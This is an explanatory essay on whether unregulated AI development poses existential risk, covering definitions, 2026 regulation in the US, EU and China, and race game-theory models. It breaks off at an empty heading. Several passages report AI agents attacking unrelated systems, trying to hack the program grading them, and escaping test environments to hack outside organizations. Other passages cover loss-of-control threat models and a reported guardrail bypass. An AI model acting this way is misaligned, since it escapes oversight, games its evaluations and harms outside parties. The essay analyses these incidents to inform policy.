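# Is Unregulated AI Development an Existential Risk? The Argument and Its Pathways

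## What the claim says and where it comes from

Unregulated AI development means building advanced artificial intelligence without binding public rules on its safety. General law, such as liability for defective products, still applies to AI companies, and the largest have made voluntary safety promises. Many researchers, joined in September 2026 by the heads of several leading AI companies, have warned that competitive development without such rules endangers humanity. Others, including US president Donald Trump, say that the warnings are exaggerated, or that slowing down would be worse because China would take the lead.

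"Existential risk" has a narrower meaning in this debate than in everyday speech, and much of the disagreement depends on this difference. A technology could put millions of people out of work, or cause the worst industrial accident in history, without posing an existential risk.

### Existential risk and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined an existential risk, in *Existential Risks* (2002), as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, later gave a shorter definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and of an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, reproduces these definitions along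 with Ord's caution that he does not mean the word "humanity" to exclude animals or the successors of Homo sapiens.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts the possible outcomes into three forms. The first is extinction, which leaves a world without humans. The second is unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive but civilization does not. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. The third is what Ord calls "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but stays stuck in a terrible state, such as a global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow.

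In discussions of AI, this last form usually appears as a permanent loss of control over the future. Ord explained the idea to Fitch using the example of chimpanzees, which are clever but whose fate depends on human decisions because humans are more intelligent and cooperate better. AI that outdid humans in the same respects could put humans in the chimpanzees' position. Loss of control and dystopia are not quite the same, though. If AI systems permanently ran the economy and the state but kept people comfortable, humanity would have lost control, but whether it had also lost its potential is debatable. Anyone who ranks loss of control alongside extinction is assuming that a future people cannot control is unlikely to go well for them.

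Existential catastrophe can't simply be defined as extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that humanity will die out some day whatever it does, at the latest when the universe runs down. Extinction would be catastrophic only if it came early.

A global catastrophe, by contrast, kills or harms people on a world scale but leaves humanity able to recover. Bostrom's example is a world war fought with conventional weapons, which would kill many people but from which later generations could rebuild. Ord's world of permanent foragers is an existential catastrophe because humanity could never recover, regardless of how many people died.

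Some of the most quoted warnings about AI describe disasters that humanity could recover from. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a disaster, but not an existential one by the definitions above. Amodei adds that the scale of damage would keep growing as AI became more powerful, and an argument for existential risk has to establish this further step.

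### AGI, superintelligence and misalignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. These tasks include writing software, running a research project and planning a business, but not physical labour. The AGI threshold gets more attention than it deserves. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that a system can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, so long as it surpasses enough of them.

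Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most researchers who expect it soon think it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. This could lead to very rapid progress, known as an intelligence explosion. The term "superintelligence" now has a confusing second use. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the US government to adopt "Super Intelligence" as its preferred name for AI in official documents, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. "SI" in a federal document may therefore refer to an ordinary chatbot.

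Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious. Developers of modern systems adjust an enormous network over many training steps until it behaves well on the cases they test, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, which is why Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed". Problems arise when the system encounters a situation unlike those in its training. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026, by Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had told them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Pachocki notes that the same agents did follow a rule against tricking people into giving them access. They had learned that rule but did not apply the principle behind it to similar cases.

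### The argument in five premises

People who call unregulated AI development an existential risk seldom set out their reasoning in full. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. No binding rule restrains the leading developers.
2. Competition makes those developers accept more danger than they otherwise would.
3. AI advances too fast for the usual repair after accidents, in which people find out what went wrong and fix it before something worse happens.
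4. At least one pathway, meaning a chain of causes that starts with AI development, then leads to an unrecoverable outcome with a probability worth acting on.
5. Binding rules would lower that probability.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on the country and what its existing law covers. Even where it is true, harm does not follow from it alone, because a company with no legal duty to be careful might be careful anyway. The argument needs premise 2 to explain why good intentions would not be enough. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, made this point about their own employers in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saying that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Critics who have little trust in the industry's leaders can agree with this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the commentator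 Dave Karpf (2026) calls a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and objects to letting the same companies set the pace.

Premise 3 is about the time between a warning and a disaster. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and regulators acted on what they found. Ord told Fitch that existential catastrophes rule this method out by definition, since nobody is left to do better next time. That is true of the final catastrophe, but smaller accidents may well come first, and people can learn from those. So the premise has to be that the smaller accidents will come too late, or that institutions will respond too slowly. Amodei argued that institutions are slow in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He observes that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible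 line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the big AI companies. Few legislatures have rewritten a field of law in four years.

One pathway, gradual disempowerment, does not depend on premise 3. People slowly lose influence in this pathway as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. This could take decades. People could have plenty of time and understand every step as it happened, yet lack the will or the power to turn back, because each step benefited whoever took it and those who wanted to reverse course had by then lost the means to do so. Evidence that AI progress was levelling off would therefore weaken the case for the fast pathways considerably but leave the case for this one roughly unchanged.

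Premise 4 requires only one working pathway. The main candidates are loss of control (people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off important AI systems), military escalation, misuse by small groups, and gradual disempowerment. Refuting one of them lowers the total probability but does not refute the premise. But four weak pathways do not necessarily add up to a strong one.

The words "worth acting on" are vague, and probably have to be. Nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened, so Ord recommends what he calls evidential probabilities, which are judgements based on the best available evidence and some forward reasoning. He conceded to Fitch that this way of thinking risks overreaction, since institutions convinced that they must never fail even once could overreach and shrink humanity's prospects in a different way.

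Regulation enters the conclusion only through premise 5. Someone could accept the first four premises, think AI extremely dangerous, and still deny that rules would help, perhaps because no one could enforce them. That person would consider AI development an existential risk whether or not it was regulated.

### A comparison of two worlds

The claim that "no regulation is an existential risk" compares a world without rules to one with them. Unlike an asteroid, the absence of a law can destroy a civilization only by making some other cause more likely or more severe. Ord calls such things *risk factors*. His example is war between great powers, which might not end humanity directly but raises the danger from nuclear weapons and much else. To estimate its effect, he asks how much existential risk would disappear if such a war were ruled out for the coming century, and guesses perhaps a tenth.

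The same method applies to AI rules. Let $C$ stand for an existential catastrophe caused by AI within some fixed period. The relevant quantity is

$$\Delta = P(C \mid \text{no binding rules}) - P(C \mid \text{binding rules})$$

that is, the probability of catastrophe without rules minus the probability with them. Invented figures show why this matters. A pessimist who believes the probability is 10% without rules and 9% with them puts the difference at one percentage point. An optimist who believes it is 2% without rules and 0.5% with them puts it at one and a half. The optimist thinks AI much safer and has the stronger reason to want regulation. Forecasts of the overall chance of disaster, which attract most of the publicity, supply at best one of the two terms.

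In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends the underlying assumption that human choices can change the probability. He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. This is a reason to think that $\Delta$ could be large, but it does not show that any particular law would make it large. "Binding rules" could mean anything from a duty to publish risk assessments to a cap on the speed of automated AI research, and these would have very different effects.

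The difference could also be negative. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, argued in September 2026 that if Congress rushed to regulate, the country would "lose the race to China". If rules held back careful developers but not careless ones, the world with rules might be more dangerous than the one without. The best argument Pachocki sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI, and a rule that delays dangerous models may also delay defensive ones. An estimate of the second term has to include these side effects.

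Rules that only postpone a catastrophe lower its probability this decade but not in the long run, unless people use the extra time to make AI safer. Amodei estimates that even an extra year or two spent on alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. This is a developer's judgement about his own field, and no one has tested it.

### From the 2023 letters to the White House accord

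The current public debate over these questions dates from 2023. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of experts and public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

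People could agree with the Statement without committing to a remedy. Amodei signed it, but he still maintains that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind about slowing down because of the capability of the models of 2026.

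On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number of signatories later reached 1,171. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research. Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the option to slow down but were not yet asking anyone to do so. The signatories included Amodei and Pachocki, as well as the chief scientist of Meta's AI division and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

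Pachocki went further in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September. He wrote that, based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He also reported that one of the company's main safety tools, reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, was becoming less reliable. He believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In line with premise 5, he called for "widely mandated safety bars" that his own company would have to meet and that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

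Amodei posted *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, six days after Pachocki's essay. He gave two reasons for his change of view: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors, and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents would do. In the first step of his plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting, and in his November sequel he called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable.

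His rivals quickly agreed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did so the same day and said his company would match Anthropic's commitment, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI also agreed. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft to the list.

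Trump refused the next day, telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He conceded that guardrails were possible but said that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen, and on 14 September he called the matter a hoax. His adviser David Sacks told the companies that if the unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should go ahead and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks was questioning the companies' motives and in effect denying premise 2, since his advice works only if a company can realistically slow down while its competitors do not.

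The administration settled on self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document providing for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but the accord is voluntary and mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei signed it and called it "a start". In the same week, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Abroad, the White House took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed, but Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety more broadly, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with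 China on AI safety* (2026).

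## How far AI development is regulated in late 2026

The argument's first premise, that no binding rule restrains the leading developers, is false as it stands. California has had a law on frontier models in force since January 2026, and the European Union can fine the companies that make them. But people who complain of "no regulation" may mean any of four things:

- No law at all applies to AI companies.
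- No law deals specifically with AI.
- Laws on AI may exist, but the safety of frontier models rests on voluntary commitments.
- No public authority has the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

The claim that no law at all applies is false everywhere, since companies are liable for injuries they cause and hacking with AI is still a crime. The other three claims are true only in some places.

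| | Law written for AI? | Binding safety duties for frontier models? | Power to stop a release? | Power to stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | On narrow topics such as deepfakes | No | Improvised, through export controls | No AI-specific power |
| California and New York | Yes | Yes, mainly planning and disclosure | No | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the EU market | Probably not |
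| China | Yes | Mostly about content | Yes, for services to the public | Not in its AI rules |

### The United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they were training very large models and to share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025. His own order of 23 January made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (text from the legal database Counsel Stack). According to Garekar, the AI Action Plan that followed in July aimed to speed up innovation while reducing federal scrutiny.

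Worry about AI-assisted hacking led the US government to resume some oversight of AI in 2026. Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked the draft executive order. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's period for reviewing AI models from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

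Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to other partners. The order expressly does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Because the tests concern only hacking, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. At the federal level, safety therefore depends on voluntary commitments, and the White House accord of September added more.

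The states have gone further. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Both apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) reports that Amodei praises this limit for sparing small firms, though startups dispute that it spares them much. SB 53 also counts a model as "frontier" only if its training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, so the law does not cover an equally capable model trained with less computing. Neither law sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

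These state laws may not last. The administration's preferred way to remove them is pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but his administration can challenge one in court. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination after an earlier White House order on a national AI framework.

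Congress could pre-empt state law. A bipartisan House draft of 4 June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would pre-empt state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That would probably suspend much of SB 53. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing stronger federal rules, again in exchange for overriding state laws. These would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

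The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further because it would apply to training itself. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems that show listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalize AI that already exists. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

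### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had no AI safety law to rely on, but it still took two leading models off the market in a single evening. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

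According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter followed a warning from another US company. Researchers had reportedly found a way past the guardrails that keep users from the models' full hacking abilities. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #173*, identifies the company as Amazon and thinks the case was weak. He writes that the supposed bypass amounted to asking the model to fix insecure code, which reveals the flaws, and that older models easily found the same ones. He adds that no developer could fix this, because a model that can write secure code can also recognize insecure code. Anthropic also called the weaknesses minor and common to other models. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, so outsiders had difficulty judging the dispute.

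Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department had used such letters fairly regularly for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It based this one on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation against diverting goods to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

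Mayer Brown considers both applications novel. A Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, covered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) but not models as such. The Commerce Department also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks that power today. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued to overturn the directive.

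Two weeks after the shutdown, a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Such cooperation was officially voluntary under the June order, but it is hard to see a request as entirely voluntary when the government has just shut down a competitor's product.

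The government can therefore stop releases in practice, but this power is poorly suited to the dangers in this debate because export law concerns foreigners. It offers little protection against a model that is dangerous when Americans use it, or dangerous by itself, and the letter's terms did not stop Anthropic's American staff from training a successor. Because the letter was secret, other developers could not learn from it how to avoid the same treatment. Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security concludes that unless the government considers broader safety rules, Commerce may have only "one-off, private directives" to use.

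Anthropic supported giving the government such a power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published earlier the same week, Amodei had called for mandatory testing and for authority to block or reverse unsafe releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described this as far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering. After the shutdown, the company repeated the demand but asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

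### The European Union

Unlike the US federal government, the EU has a law that names the dangers of AI and an agency with powers to act on them. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists loss of control, attacks on computer systems, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address. These companies must also evaluate their models, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

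These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Under Article 93 (European Commission, consolidated text), it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's AI Office is small for the job, with 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

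The first test of these powers began within weeks. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about incidents in which their AI agents had left test environments and hacked outside organizations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office had found them insufficient. The office asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

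The companies may have a good defence, because both incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. According to recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties for general-purpose models start only when a provider places a model on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) analyses the text clause by clause.

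The same recital supports the opposite view. It treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A laboratory may have done this if its engineers work every day with a coding agent based on an unreleased model. A separate exemption covers systems developed for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, but an agent that also does a company's commercial engineering would have trouble qualifying. Pistillo finds the arguments for covering such internal use more persuasive in places but calls the matter an open question. A court may have to settle it.

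Vague exemptions could let the law miss a model's escape from a leading laboratory, and they can also leave the wrong people liable. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who post code or models online alongside their papers could be liable under the Act.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore does almost nothing about military escalation, one of the pathways to catastrophe.

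### China and international agreements

China has binding AI rules and enforces them, but they mainly govern the content AI produces for the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" in their output. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

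The Interim Measures do not apply to organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a very dangerous model and use it internally without breaking the Measures. An official 2025 safety framework discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance. But gaps in the rules probably matter less in China than elsewhere, because the Communist Party has many other ways to stop companies from doing things it dislikes.

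No international agreement fills these gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is more relevant. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, and promised outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, which together have jurisdiction over most frontier developers, did not sign, and neither did two of those developers, Google and Meta.

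### Liability without an AI law

Garekar reports that Sacks told the companies that asked for a slowdown that they "face massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. Advocates of regulation tend to overlook this point. Liability for defective products doesn't require an AI statute. It also doesn't require a regulator who knows in advance which precautions work, because the threat of damages gives companies a reason to find out for themselves.

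It is uncertain how well product liability law works for AI. Many US courts have hesitated to treat software as a product, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the maker of a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. If a criminal used the model, the company will argue that the criminal caused the damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. But it compensates only private individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a business would have to sue on other grounds if an AI agent wrecked its network.

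Liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth \$1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing \$100 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the world is \$1 trillion, but the expected cost to the company is only \$10 billion, since bankruptcy caps its loss. Liability therefore gives the company about a hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. So liability probably discourages smaller accidents, including some that might otherwise grow into larger ones, but its effect weakens as the potential harm approaches existential scale.

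### Training and use inside the laboratories

Nearly all the rules described so far take effect when a company offers a model to others. None requires a permit to start a training run, however large. The EU comes closest by requiring developers that intend to sell in Europe to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass $10^{25}$ training operations, but this requirement does not delay training.

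Companies are almost as free to use models internally, though the most capable models are usually used there before release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, and cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A two-month lead matters more when AI is speeding up the research. A company can use a model to design the next one without selling it, so the recursive self-improvement that worries Pachocki and Amodei could begin before most of these laws applied.

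California's SB 53 is the main exception. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models, and is clearer on this point than the EU's law. But each company writes its own plan, chooses the thresholds and judges whether it has met them. The premise that AI development is unregulated therefore holds only in the narrower sense that no binding rule limits how capable a model a developer may train, or how much of its own research it may hand over to a model.

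## Whether competition makes developers cut back on safety

The argument's second premise is that competition makes the leading developers accept more danger than they otherwise would. This isn't obvious, because competition usually improves products and customers want AI that does what they ask. But a company that expects the first builder of AGI to win nearly everything may decide to take less care in order to finish first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how a race could reduce safety by leaving less time, money and staff for alignment research, and by making rivals more secretive and less willing to work on safety together.

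### A race in which everyone sees the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it fails, there is a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

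A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the level of enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when $e = 0$ and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e = 1$.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by a margin $d$. The leader would like to be as safe as possible without losing. If it chooses safety $s$, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below $s - d$. The follower's AI would then work with a probability just under $s - d$, and that is also the follower's expected payoff. If the follower lets the leader win instead, it can expect $s(1 - e)$. Overtaking therefore pays only if

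$$s - d > s(1 - e), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s > \frac{d}{e}$$

So $d/e$, capped at 1, is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. With a margin of 0.2 and full enmity, that level is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. At half enmity, it is 0.4. The follower could still overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be just under 0.2, and it gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind. Armstrong and colleagues treat $d/e$ as the level the leader will actually choose. It is really an upper limit, because a leader facing a follower that takes no precautions can stay ahead only if its own safety level is no higher than $d$.

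Everyone in this example judges the risk correctly. The leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster because, if it were more careful, it would lose to a follower that was even more careless.

Before anyone knows how large the margin will be, the risk depends on enmity and on what the teams know about each other. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas with $\mu = 1$. At that value, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability.

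| What the teams know | Full enmity ($e = 1$) | Half enmity ($e = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Surprisingly, more information mostly raises it. A team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to cut safety, since a small cut probably won't change who wins but will certainly make its own AI more dangerous, whereas knowing that a rival is just behind gives it a strong reason to cut. More competitors usually raise the risk too, from 50% to 80% with five uninformed teams at full enmity. The risk falls when skill counts for more than risk-taking. For two fully informed, fully hostile teams, doubling $\mu$ lowers it from 67% to 42%.

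In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the case in which no team knows how capable any team is, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. But AI companies can now measure a rival's new model on public benchmarks within days of its release, though they know less about models their rivals haven't released.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that every unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, but some real safety work doesn't slow development. For example, training an AI system to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so companies would do it in any race. The model also has a single finishing line and leaves out customers, courts and small accidents along the way. It does show that well-informed, rational developers can take enormous risks if safety slows them down and they hate losing.

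### When both sides would rather not race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the US research organization RAND study governments instead of laboratories. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit $A$, and the other receives $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to $x$. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss $c$, which represents catastrophes such as an uncontrolled AGI or a war between great powers.

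By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to $1 - x$. Against a cautious rival, this is worth doing if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is 0.3. The left-hand side is then 16. If $c$ is only 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and can expect 50 each, rather than the 60 each could expect if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If $c$ is 30, a country does worse by accelerating when its rival is cautious, so it is stable for both to hold back.

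Mutual racing is also stable at $c = 30$. Once one country has accelerated, both will suffer the harm anyway, so the other only loses ground by holding back. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to, so mistrust alone can keep a race going.

The game the governments are playing depends on how large they believe $c$ to be. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who takes the case for racing seriously should believe $c$ is large. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might go to war to prevent the United States from building it, and losing control of such a system would be ruinous. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a "trust dilemma". A later RAND paper, Root's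 *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), similarly finds that adding cumulative existential risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

The RAND analysis is more optimistic than *Racing to the Precipice* because restraint is stable in its model if the fear of disaster is strong enough. In the older model, the severity of a disaster is fixed, and safety declines gradually as the race gets closer or more hostile. The RAND analysis is more pessimistic about what happens when the cautious country wins. It assumes that both countries still suffer $c$, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* whether a disaster happens depends only on the winner's precautions. The RAND assumption is probably too harsh, since a reckless loser might stop before building anything dangerous.

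Abraham and colleagues consider it essential that each country can verify what the other is doing, while Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge usually raises the danger. These conclusions may not conflict, because they concern different kinds of information. A competitor has reason to cut corners if it learns that a rival has nearly caught up, but reason to keep its own safeguards if it learns that the rival has kept the ones it promised. A real inspection would tend to reveal both the rival's progress and its safeguards.

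Abraham and colleagues also have the countries play repeatedly, and in each round AGI may arrive and end the game. If the prize for being first outweighs the shared risk, cooperation is easiest when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because each side expects to benefit from cooperating for a long time. As AGI gets closer, those expected benefits shrink relative to the prize. Governments that wait for convincing evidence that AGI is near may therefore find an agreement harder to keep.

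### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

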